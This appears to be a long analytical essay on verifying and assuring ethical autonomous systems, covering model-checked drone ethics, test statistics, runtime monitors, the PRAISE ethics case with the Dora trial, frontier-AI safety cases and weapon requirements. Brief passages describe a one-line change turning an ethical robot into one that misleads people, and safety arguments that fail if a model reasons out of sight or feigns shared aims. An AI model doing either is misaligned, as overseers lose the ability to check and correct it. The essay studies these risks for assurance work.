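A model checker explores every state a program can reach, given a description of how its surroundings may behave, and looks for any state in which a required property fails. Testing runs the program on only a selection of cases. The Liverpool team's tool checks the agent's actual code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same tool, partly because checking before use doesn't slow the machine down.

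Dennis and colleagues applied the approach to a scenario in which another aircraft flies straight at the drone. The Rules of the Air require the drone to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then generates three options: a left turn, which breaks that rule; a return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft; and an emergency landing, which carries that risk and others. During the check, the intruder could appear or vanish at any moment, and each plan could succeed or fail. This produced 54 states, and checking each property took less than half a minute.

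The proof showed that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every other plan it hadn't yet tried violated one at least as serious. A later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), adds the necessary qualification that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A belief here is a statement stored in the program, such as "landing on the road endangers infrastructure". The proof establishes that the agent follows its ranking, given its beliefs.

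The proof does not establish that the agent's beliefs are true. In the prototype, programmers wrote the emergency plans and their labels by hand for each scenario. If a real planner missed a cyclist and labelled the road empty, the agent would land there and the proof would still be valid.

They also did not prove that the ranking is right, and their paper accidentally includes an example of a wrong one. In a third scenario, the drone's brakes fail on a runway. The text ranks hitting a manned aircraft as most serious, followed by hitting people, hitting airport equipment and damaging the drone itself, so the drone turns left into the runway lights. But the printed code reverses the four ranks, probably by mistake. An agent that applied the paper's rule to the printed numbers would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would correctly confirm that it had followed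 its ranking.

The description of the robot's surroundings can also be wrong. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person, but they did prove that nobody fell in, as far as the robot could tell, if it had detected both the danger and a safe path to that person. However, the robot could move to any square on the grid in a single step, so it couldn't lose time by turning back and forth, and the proof could not have revealed the dithering that ruined 14 of the 33 physical runs.

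The ranking needs evidence from people. Winfield and colleagues describe one attempt, in which Michael and Susan Anderson trained a system called GenEth on ethicists' judgements and then asked a panel of five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject. The most disputed question was whether a carer should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change the patient's mind. The panel was small, and patients might have answered differently.

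Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system with built-in ethical rules is correct, and call for a more systematic account of which properties to prove. The tools for checking these systems are still in development. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) built a prototype that checks models of obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions, and measured whether the computation was feasible.

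### How many trials perception needs

Whether the beliefs are true depends mostly on perception, which engineers have to test statistically. Suppose the machine fails in each trial with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a clean run so long that a machine failing at rate *p* would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

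(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a failure rate of one in 1,000, *n* is 2,995, or about 3,000 trials, as in the comparison of robots with soldiers. For one in 10,000, it is about 30,000. If the machine fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the one-in-1,000 claim.

The formula also shows that a few successful runs prove little. Winfield and colleagues don't state how many runs they did with one e-puck in danger. If they did 20, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

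In the invented delivery fleet, one encounter in 100 is with somebody using a wheelchair or scooter, so the robots would need about 300,000 encounters on the street to collect 3,000 of these. Even then, they could still be missing up to ten of every 10,000 wheelchairs or scooters they encounter.

These numbers assume independent trials, conditions like those in service and a machine that doesn't change. Street tests can break all three assumptions:

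- Trials may not be independent. Three thousand camera images of one wheelchair on one afternoon are closer to a single trial. If the trials come in 100 batches of 30, and everything in a batch succeeds or fails together, the testers really have 100 trials. They can then claim a failure rate below 3%, not 0.1%.
- Conditions change. A clean run in summer is weak evidence about low winter sun or a new design of scooter.
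- The machine changes too. If engineers retrain the camera software, strictly speaking they have to start counting again.

Testers can also miss failures. If a robot doesn't recognise a wheelchair but nothing bad happens, the log may show a normal encounter.

Trials are a weaker guide to performance in war than in civil use, because the enemy chooses the conditions. An enemy who learns how a drone recognises military vehicles will disguise them, making thousands of trials against undisguised vehicles almost irrelevant.

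Rushby explains how aircraft makers manage with fewer tests than their targets seem to require. When a new type enters service there are only a few aircraft, so the maker needs confidence in just the first few months, which flight tests can provide. The record from those months then supports a forecast for a larger fleet over the next few months. An operator could introduce delivery robots in the same way, provided it counted wheelchair encounters separately and could withdraw the robots quickly.

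An ethical component makes testing harder because the system has to perceive more, and each added judgement has its own failure rate. A robot that keeps its distance from everything only has to detect that something is there. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot meant to protect people must also recognise that somebody is at risk and what the risk is, which may depend on how frail they are or whether a nurse is present.

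### A one-line change

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a very small change to an ethical robot's code can make the robot harmful. In their experiment, one humanoid robot played a person choosing between two buttons, only one of which brought a reward. A second humanoid robot played an assistant that knew which button was right.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where each action would leave both robots and calculated how good the result would be for the person (*q*_h) and for itself (*q*_e). A single line of code then set the value *q* that it tried to maximise:

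| Version | Line of code | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*_h | Pointed out the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*_e | Went to the right button itself, blocking the person if necessary |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*_h | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield worried about dishonest manufacturers, owners who could adjust the ethical settings, and above all hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons. They accepted that hackers can attack any robot, but argued that explicit ethics makes this easier because the robot's behaviour then depends on a few rules. Encryption would help, and so would having the robot check its rules with a secure server and switch off its explicit ethics if the check failed. Neither would stop the most determined attackers.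 They seriously doubted whether safety-critical robots should be given ethical decision-making at all. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, published on Robohub, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

Some machine ethicists have since defended the field, mainly against other critics, and parts of their defence apply here. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons write that they don't want these machines to be able to act unethically, and that designers and builders should be blamed for bad behaviour. That is a fair aim, but the one-line change shows that it is far from being a safeguard. Poulsen makes the more practical suggestion of letting a robot make ethical decisions only in limited situations fixed in advance. This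 would also limit what a corrupted version could do, provided that the limits were protected separately. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reject blanket arguments for or against such machines and ask which kinds suit which settings.

Explicit ethical rules do not seem to make a robot uniquely vulnerable. A wrong sign in the Munich planner's cost function could make a car choose manoeuvres that increase the risk to cyclists, whether or not anybody called that function ethical. Putting the rules in one small component also makes them easier to lock, compare with an approved copy and check again after each update. Engineers need those checks anyway, because the reversed ranks in the Liverpool code listing show that a mistake could have the same effect as an attack.

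The objection is much stronger for robots that predict what people want and how they will react. The aggressive assistant could do harm because it predicted that the person would follow its advice. A robot with a speed limit and a stop button makes no such prediction for an attacker to exploit.

### Runtime monitors and language models

A runtime monitor checks a machine's actions while it is operating and blocks or replaces those that break a rule. Arkin's governor is an early example, and the rehabilitation robot that De Sanctis and colleagues described in 2026 uses one to enforce its rules for encouraging patients. A monitor can restrain software that nobody has been able to verify, which makes it attractive for learned components. But it needs time at every decision and its own source of information. If the monitor and the planner use the same camera and that camera misses a wheelchair,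 both will miss it.

A monitor that only vetoes actions also needs a safe action to fall back on. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the early systems could only accept, reject or rank the options they were given. If every option is bad, the machine needs a way to generate better ones.

Language models can suggest options and discuss situations that no written rule covers. Formosa and Ryan thought that machines able to handle moral problems in one field could already be built, but that general-purpose ones were further off. Today's language models have narrowed that gap considerably. But they are very hard to verify, because nobody can explore every state of a large language model as the Liverpool team did when it had 54 states to check. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving a machine's top-level decisions to components with explicit symbols and rules,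 so that engineers can check the choices.

The Liverpool design suggests a compromise in which a language model proposes plans and labels each with the concerns it puts at risk, as programmers did by hand in the prototype, and a small verified program ranks the plans. The proof would still cover the ranking, but the labels would need statistical testing. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, the model would have to label some 3,000 independent situations without a serious mistake. Another language model could write the test situations quickly, but many would resemble each other, so the testers might have far fewer independent trials than they thought.

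Rushby proposes a test that would suit such a system well. Engineers repeat a decision with the people's age, gender or race changed, and treat any difference in the result as a fault. They can do this without agreeing on the right decision, as long as they agree on which characteristics shouldn't affect it. The test wouldn't work for every characteristic, since a robot probably should behave differently if the person in front of it is in a wheelchair.

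### When a fixed limit does better

Fixed limits work best when the machine can measure the relevant quantity directly and can do something safe when it reaches the limit. Poulsen thinks a surgical robot should not do ethical reasoning, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient. The governor's ban on attacking outside a marked area is a fixed limit that engineers can test thoroughly. Its proportionality table is much harder to defend, so engineers could keep the ban and leave judgments of proportionality to a commander.

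An explicit ethical component is more useful when every option breaks some limit, as with the aircraft whose brakes have failed. It can also help when the right action depends on what a particular person wants. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home robot whose owner smokes. The robot might make sure the owner knows the dangers and then leave the owner alone, which it would not do under a rule to always intervene or a rule to never intervene.

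A delivery robot falls in between, because stopping is usually safe but not when a scooter is close behind. Suppose stopping is the wrong response in 1,000 of every million encounters. A robot that always stops gets all 1,000 wrong, while one with an ethical component gets only 200 wrong. But in the other 999,000 encounters, the robot with the component sometimes keeps moving when it should stop. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the component is worth having only if it makes fewer than 800 new mistakes, or about one in 1,250 encounters. If hitting somebody is four times as bad as blocking them, the limit falls to 200, or about one in 5,000. The team would need about 15,000 trials without a failure to show that the component meets that limit. Before running those trials, the team should try a second fixed rule, such as braking gently when a rear sensor detects something close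 behind, and count how many of the 1,000 mistakes remain.

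## Arguing that the system's use is ethically acceptable

An ethics assurance case is an argument, based on evidence, that using a system in a particular place is ethically acceptable. The team behind a delivery robot might have a list of ethical requirements, a decision about who bears the risk, one or two proofs and the results of several thousand trials, but they still need this argument to justify putting the robots on the street. Engineers usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, as they would a safety case.

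To argue that a system's use is ethically acceptable, Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander start from the developers' ethical position and trace it into the design. Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York instead try to show that nobody affected by the system could reasonably object to its use.

### From an ethical position to a design decision

Menon and Alexander presented their method at a conference in 2017 and developed it in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2019). They adapted it from four principles for safety arguments in British defence, and its main claims are close to those of their 2018 ethics case.

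Suppose the developers of a self-driving car want to avoid harming children. They would take these steps:

1. State the position: "avoid harming children".
2. Choose a risk profile, a policy on which risks to reduce first. By 2019 Menon and Alexander had ten of these. The "exposure" profile gives priority to risks faced by a particular group.
3. Turn the profile into design requirements, such as sensors that are better at detecting children and telling them apart from adults.
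4. Point to the evidence in the safety case that the car meets those requirements.
5. Look for ways in which the car's behaviour could drift from the position, for example because it keeps learning or because its surroundings change.

The same position can lead to very different designs. In one of Menon and Alexander's examples, developers who fear the publicity of injuring a child make the car favour children over adults when it can't avoid hitting someone. Germany's ethics commission rejected choosing victims by age, so the developers would struggle to show that the car fits the norms of German roads. They would avoid this problem if they addressed the same fear with better sensors instead.

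Menon and Alexander deliberately allow for selfish positions. Developers worried about their reputation might choose a steady driving style that avoids common minor collisions, even if the vehicle occasionally fails to identify an object. The public might accept this style but dislike the reason for it. If developers favour passengers over pedestrians, Menon and Alexander want both groups to know. Such disclosure is a good principle, but few company lawyers would let engineers give reputation as a reason in a document that a court might later demand.

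Writing down the trace does make mistakes easier to find, including one in Menon and Alexander's own paper. They recommend the "time-critical" profile, which they define as putting immediate harm ahead of later harm, for developers who want to protect the environment. But in their example design, the developers do the opposite, choosing a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now to avoid environmental damage later. A reviewer who compared the definition with the design would notice the contradiction.

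The trace shows only that the design follows the developers' position. People outside the car have no part in choosing that position unless the developers decide to consult the public. Menon and Alexander also had no working case study and left one for later.

Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar (2017), in *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems*, wanted users to make the ethical judgement themselves. Their ethics case argues only that the provider has done enough to tell users about ethically difficult decisions. They grade each decision from 0 to 6, with higher grades for decisions that users know less about or have less influence over. One example is a car that can stop its driver from exceeding the speed limit. A driver who doesn't know this could find out while rushing a sick passenger to hospital. They grade this decision 5 in the text but 2 in their diagram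 of the argument. The evidence is a page in the manual, a sticker on the dashboard and a guidebook that tells the seller what to explain. All of it is meant to inform the driver, not pedestrians.

### The PRAISE pattern

Porter and colleagues call their template PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance. Its top claim is that using a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable. They consider the use of a system acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

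Anyone can object to anything, so the meaning of "reasonably" matters. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they count an objection as reasonable only if the objector seeks terms that others with the same aim could also accept. A taxi company that opposed wheelchair ramps purely to save money would fail this test. A pedestrian who refused extra danger for the sake of someone else's convenience would probably pass.

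The claim is about use because this covers the other possibilities. A well-designed system can be misused, and good intentions can't redeem a system whose makers behaved unethically. Five arguments support it:

| Argument | What the team must show | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Each group that is supposed to benefit really does, and will go on benefiting | A table of benefits by group |
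| Non-maleficence | The system causes no unjustified harm to any group | A table of remaining risks by group |
| Human autonomy | The system doesn't unduly limit people's control over it or over their own lives | A table of limits on autonomy by group |
| Justice | The benefits, risks and limits in those tables are fairly distributed | Changes to the system or to how people use it |
| Transparency | People have the information to judge all the other claims | Records and explanations |

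Only the justice argument supports the top claim directly. The first three arguments provide the inputs to the justice argument, so a large total benefit can't make a use acceptable if one group bears the burden.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide. Those affected include passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, the workers who build and run the taxis, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council.

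For beneficence, the team identifies what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. Residents might get cleaner air, for instance, but somebody would have to measure the improvement. Regulators seldom require this analysis, and safety engineers don't usually require it either, since a system can be safe without benefiting anyone. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

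The ordinary safety case belongs in the non-maleficence argument, where it covers physical injury. The team then adds hazards that a safety case normally leaves out, such as anxiety, loss of privacy and loss of work. Menon and Alexander put their ethics case beside the safety case, but under PRAISE, safety is part of ethics. The ethics argument for a robo-taxi with an inadequate safety case would therefore fail, however much good the taxi did.

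The autonomy argument covers the people closest to the system. The robo-taxi shouldn't manipulate or deceive them, and it should respond to what they would consider important. A woman travelling alone at night, for example, might not want it to stop for a drunken stag party. People should be able to consent to the service or opt out, though Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent for them where asking everyone is impractical. People should also be able to stop a malfunctioning taxi or get out of its way. If the taxi fails, stopping safely may be better than handing control to a passenger, who might then be blamed for a crash they had little chance of preventing.

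Transparency covers both the machine and the people who made it. If the taxis regularly failed to give way at certain junctions, investigators would need to know what the software had detected and why engineers had chosen its training data. The information has to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear, so ten thousand pages of logs would not qualify. Porter and colleagues take this standard from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for good conversation.

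### One branch of the robo-taxi case

One hazard in the example is that the taxi's software may be worse at detecting some pedestrians because its training data didn't represent the local population. The table follows this hazard for wheelchair users. Its claims come from PRAISE, but Porter and colleagues leave most of the evidence open, so the right-hand column is illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence |
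|---|---|
| Using robo-taxis in this area is ethically acceptable | Definitions of the purpose, the area and the system, and the completed justice argument |
| The benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | The three tables, and records of what each group said about them |
| The taxis cause no unjustified harm | A list of affected groups and hazards, with the names of those who helped to write it |
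| The team has managed the risk to wheelchair users from poor detection | The relevant part of the safety case, and the evidence for the four claims below |
| The team has identified the right kind of hazard | Counts of wheelchairs in the training images, near-miss reports and interviews with wheelchair users |
| The team has estimated its likelihood properly | The rate of missed wheelchairs, from about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss if the target is below one in 1,000 |
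| The team has estimated its severity properly | Injury records for wheelchair users hit at the speeds the taxi travels |
| The team will keep the hazard under control in service | Regular counts of misses and collisions per wheelchair encounter, with a level at which the service stops |

Suppose the tests show that the taxi fails to detect one in 1,000 wheelchair users and one in 10,000 people on foot. The team enters both figures in the table of remaining risks. Wheelchair users are ten times as likely to go undetected, and if the taxis have no ramps, they bear that higher risk without being able to ride, which is the main benefit.

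The operator could fit ramps, retrain the software or keep the taxis away from the streets around the hospital. Ramps are probably the quickest option and would let wheelchair users share in the benefit, but they would not reduce the tenfold difference in detection. Wheelchair users might reasonably want both ramps and retraining.

### Weighing things that have no common unit

A justice argument has three parts:

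- The team removes unacceptable combinations of roles. No group should bear risk and gain nothing, or gain very little without compensation, and nobody at risk should have their autonomy unduly limited. Human taxi drivers who might lose their jobs would need retraining, new work or some other meaningful compensation.
- The team checks that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Residents on low incomes might have to go further to find an affordable ride once robo-taxis replaced the cheaper services near the station.
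- The team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, go through what remains. They move back and forth between their reactions to particular results, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody needs further changes to support it. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

The last part might lead the robo-taxi operator to promise to publish air-quality data and review the service if air quality falls below an agreed level. The operator might also have to guarantee passengers' privacy and change the route area to protect vulnerable pedestrians.

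The different kinds of benefit and harm have no common unit. Engineers can compare one injury rate with another, but they can't subtract a loss of privacy from cleaner air. Porter and colleagues rely on people to reach an agreement, which is more honest than inventing a score. This works well when a small change removes the objection. In the earlier example of a driverless taxi fleet, waiting behind cyclists on narrow streets halved the number of cyclists injured, so cyclists would have much less to object to.

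If no such change is available, PRAISE gives little guidance. Cyclists can object that the fleet would injure ten more of them a year than human drivers do. But if the city refuses the fleet, 35 more people in cars will suffer serious injuries, and they can reasonably object to the refusal. The definition of acceptability covers only the decision to deploy. A team could, and probably should, include people harmed by the status quo among those affected, but then every available decision might be one that somebody could reasonably reject.

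The result also depends on who takes part in the discussion. Porter and colleagues worry that the richest and loudest parties could dominate it. They considered asking people to reason as if they didn't know their own position in society, an approach similar to the one in Geisslinger's survey on sharing out road risk. But they thought it more practical to hold everyone to the shared aim of finding an acceptable result, with good representation for those most at risk and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on track. They leave open how far the list of affected people should extend. It could include the miners who dig up the metals for the taxi, the workers who label its training images, and the city's residents decades from now.

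PRAISE in this form seems unable to justify the use of any weapon. An enemy soldier bears risk from the weapon and gains nothing, and the team is supposed to remove that combination of roles. Defence engineers could still use the pattern to think about their own troops or civilians, but they would need another account of when intended harm is justified.

### The trial on Dora

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes one application to a real system on its web page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*. The system is Dora, Ufonia's AI system that telephones patients to talk about their symptoms. Its best-tested use is to check on people after cataract surgery and pick out those who need to speak to a clinician. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) report in *Ethics in conversation* that 12 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England, had commissioned it.

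The six authors, three from York and three from Ufonia, worked through the pattern themselves in four workshops. They had yet to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians, hospital managers or regulators.

There was good evidence for some of the benefits. In one review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment. A separate economic analysis compared 92 patients followed up by Dora with 97 followed up in the usual way, and found a saving of about £2,550, or roughly £28 for each Dora patient. In one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the new target was three or four. Patients who couldn't use Dora, for example because they didn't speak English, might also benefit from the shorter wait. A thorough justice argument would also need to establish which patients were among the 273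 who didn't answer or complete the call, and whether hearing or language was the reason.

Surprisingly, much of the risk might fall on clinicians. If Dora takes the easy calls, clinicians are left with the difficult ones, which could exhaust them faster, and trainees could lose a chance to practise. The hospital decides to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little opportunity to refuse, and nobody can realistically supervise Dora's calls to 80 patients at once. If something goes wrong, the clinician may still get the blame. Kaas and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

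Ufonia had already analysed how Dora might fail and harm a patient, and NHS standards require work on clinical safety. Those methods concentrate on patients, so the workshops plausibly found something the earlier work would have missed. Kaas and colleagues suggested offering patients a call from a person or a number to ring, supporting clinicians' training, and settling who is responsible for what. They don't report that anyone made these changes.

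Their conclusion about justice did not yet show that Dora passed the test. They found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but only on the assumption that the limits on autonomy were not "undue", and they had left open whether the limits on clinicians were undue.

Dora's accuracy also shows why the lack of a common unit matters. In one study, Dora flagged 94% of the patients whom an ophthalmologist thought needed attention, and cleared 86% of those who didn't. Suppose 50 patients in every 1,000 need attention. Dora would flag 47 of them and miss three. It would also flag 133 patients unnecessarily and clear 817 correctly. Somebody has to decide whether sparing 817 people an appointment justifies missing three who needed one. It would help to know how many a nurse on the telephone would miss, but Kaas and colleagues say that comparison still needs to be explored.

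The trial was interim, and further workshops were planned with a wider group. The remaining work was to define "unjustified" harm, find ways to compare different kinds of benefit and risk, and consider environmental damage, which had been left out.

### Joining ethics to engineering: the BIG argument

PRAISE shows what a team should argue about detecting wheelchairs, but not how to train a camera system to detect them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines PRAISE with two other York methods, SACE and AMLAS. SACE is used to argue that an autonomous system is safe in a complex environment, and AMLAS to argue that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its role in the system. BIG stands for balanced (covering safety alongside other ethical issues), integrated (joining the social and technical arguments) and grounded (building on established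 safety practice).

The robo-taxi team could apply all three methods to the wheelchair problem. Under PRAISE, they might decide that wheelchair users must face no more risk than other pedestrians. Under SACE, they would work out what this requires on real streets, such as slowing down in time near dropped kerbs. Under AMLAS, they would set a matching detection rate for the camera software and collect evidence that the software achieves it. If it falls short, they have to take that result back through SACE to PRAISE and reconsider whether the service is fair. Without these links between the methods, an ethics team could go on assuming equal risk for months after the engineers had measured something else.

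Habli and colleagues also extended the argument to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They fit PRAISE poorly because its top claim needs an intended purpose and context. The robo-taxi operates in a five-mile area, whereas people may use one language model to plan a holiday, write software or ask about a disease. The developer can't list everyone affected, let alone bring them together.

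Developers can argue from what the model can do and what would stop it from doing harm, instead of relying on a fixed context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that, for models with much more dangerous capabilities, developers could argue either that their safeguards work or that the model won't use those capabilities to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), whose arguments Habli and colleagues adapted, rates 16 possible arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful models, and none got full marks on all three. One of the best-rated arguments relies on models reasoning in writing that people can read, and it fails if a model can do the important reasoning without writing it down.

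Lloyd's Register Foundation, a partner in the York centre, states in *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* that BIG "enables and supports the safe deployment of frontier AI models". The evidence for this claim is thin. On its page about *The BIG Argument*, the centre names no system to which anyone has applied the full argument.

Later work has also been mostly theoretical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) aimed to use methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power to rethink the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier models. Their case study covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. They drew on earlier theoretical sketches of safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction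 for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for different kinds of claim, argument and evidence.

These templates could help developers write clearer cases, but work on frontier models concentrates on catastrophic risks. A developer could argue convincingly that a model won't help anyone build a weapon without addressing the clinicians who take the blame for its mistakes. Of the York methods, only PRAISE was designed to find that kind of problem, and it has to be applied to a particular use. Hospitals and other organisations that use these models may therefore have to write the ethics case themselves, which requires information that only the developer has.

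### Do assurance cases lead to better decisions?

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. They start with the conclusion and look for support, so they can easily overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised safety cases for this reason and thinks engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

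The best-known British example of a flawed safety case is that of an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people treated it as paperwork and assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

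An ethics case is probably more vulnerable to this than a safety case. If a safety argument is wrong, an accident such as a fire eventually shows it, but nothing so obvious happens when a team wrongly decides that a limit on somebody's autonomy isn't "undue".

There is some evidence on the other side. The Dora paper lists ways in which the system might harm clinicians, even though half of its authors worked for the company that makes it. Assurance cases also have a long record in dangerous industries. Britain adopted them for offshore oil after the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform explosion of 1988. But regulators introduced them because of the disaster, not because a trial had shown that they worked, and their effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed afterwards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends them as a way to stress-test a developer's own risk assessment,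 which is a sensible reason to try them but does not show how well they work.

Porter and colleagues proposed judging PRAISE by whether teams can complete it, whether it reveals problems that other methods miss, and whether it leads to practical changes that make a system's effects fairer. Dora partly meets the first two tests on the published evidence, but there are only suggestions for the third. Porter and colleagues also hope that, in the longer term, people will welcome systems with an ethics case more readily than systems without one, though a good public-relations campaign could have the same effect.

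No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of ethics assurance cases with other methods, though it wouldn't be especially hard. Researchers could give 20 teams the same description of a delivery service containing ten planted ethical problems. Half the teams would use PRAISE and half an ordinary list of ethical hazards, for the same number of hours, and the researchers would count the problems each team found. They should also include a service that nobody ought to approve, because the most important result would be how many teams rejected it.

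Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that writing an ethics case helps people notice problems, but much less reasonable to treat a finished case as proof that the system is acceptable. A lot depends on the reviewer, who should be independent of the team and have the power to refuse approval.

### Questions for a reviewer

- **What result would have stopped the project?** The team should have written this down before the trials. If they can't name one, the case was probably never going to reach any other conclusion.
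- **Who is missing from the list of people affected?** An hour on the pavement where the robots will run is a good check. So is asking who will have to deal with the machine's mistakes, because that is how the Dora team came to the clinicians.
- **What did the affected people change?** The team should be able to point to a design decision that is different because of them. Minutes of a meeting show only that they attended.
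- **What happens if nobody deploys the system?** The answer should cover the people who would gain from it as well as those it puts at risk, and should include cheaper alternatives such as hiring more staff.
- **Who decided what "undue", "tolerable" and "reasonable" mean here?** The reviewer can underline these words, replace each with its opposite and see which evidence contradicts the new sentence. If none does, the claim has no support.
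- **Are the benefits as well supported as the risks?** Teams often have test results for harm and only a business plan for benefit.
- **Does a single thread hold?** The reviewer should pick one ethical requirement at random and follow it down to a test result, then pick one test result and follow it back up. This takes an afternoon and would have caught the mistaken fuel example.
- **Who will make each promised change, by when and with whose money?** "The provider could offer a human call" is not yet a control.
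- **When does the case expire?** Retrained software, a new district or a change in who uses the pavement could each make it out of date. A fixed date helps as well, as with the British military's annual ethics statements, because a team may not notice gradual change.

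## What a weapon must be shown to do: law, human control and intended harm

Since the York pattern can't justify the use of a weapon, armed forces need another account of when harm is acceptable. They take most of it from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL allows combatants to kill enemy combatants, but it limits whom they may attack and how much harm their attacks may do to civilians.

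A safety case covers very little of this. Defence Standard 00-056 treats an accident as unintended harm, so the safety case for a missile is mainly about warheads that explode in storage and missiles that fly off course. A missile that reliably hits whatever its operator selects would pass, even though the operator could select a working hospital.

### Between an accident and an intended effect

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) describes harmful effects as "distinct from the intended military effects of certain capabilities". It still lists the targets of military action among the people a project must identify and consider. It also calls for a clear demonstration that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider negative impacts, given the information available in the context of use.

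A good deal lies between an accident and an intended effect, as five invented missile strikes show:

| Strike | Did the missile work? | Did the commander intend the harm? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guidance fails and the missile hits a school | No | No | The safety case |
| The missile destroys the enemy tank the commander chose | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| The missile hits the chosen house, but software has confused the man inside, a civilian, with an enemy officer | Yes | The strike, but not a civilian's death | Checks on identification |
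| The missile destroys a tank and kills two bystanders, as the commander expected | Yes | Foreseen, but not wanted | The rule of proportionality |
| The missile hits a group of prisoners, on the commander's orders | Yes | Yes | Military law and discipline |

The strike on the wrong man is the hardest to classify. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. On a literal reading, the strike doesn't meet this definition, because the commander meant to hit that house. But one could answer that the commander meant to attack an enemy officer and never intended to target the man who died.

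The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes the missile misses five times, and in 40 others it hits what the operator selected but kills the wrong person. The failure rate is 0.5% if only misses count, but 4.5% if those 40 strikes are included.

The British policy requires projects to reduce "unexpected or unintended biases or harms" from AI systems. That should cover the man's death if software misidentified him, but it might not if a human analyst confused the two men, even though the result would be the same. Often the software will suggest a match and the analyst will accept it. The simplest remedy is to count every strike on somebody who was not a lawful target, whatever the cause, and then work out how much of the error came from the sensor, the software, the analyst and the commander.

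### Three rules of war as requirements

Three rules of IHL provide most of the protection for civilians. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, and treating people as civilians when their status is in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

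Suppose an army wants a drone that circles over an area for up to an hour, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and attacks them without asking anyone. Engineers could start with these requirements:

| Rule | Candidate requirement | What testers can check beforehand | What the commander has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The drone attacks only listed types of armoured vehicle, and holds off if unsure | How often it attacks tractors, buses and ambulances, in realistic weather and with decoys about | Whether the armoured vehicles there are still military targets, and how many civilians are around |
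| Proportionality | The drone doesn't attack if it detects more than a set number of people nearby | How well it detects people, where the warhead lands and how far fragments travel | What destroying a vehicle is worth that day, and so where to set the number |
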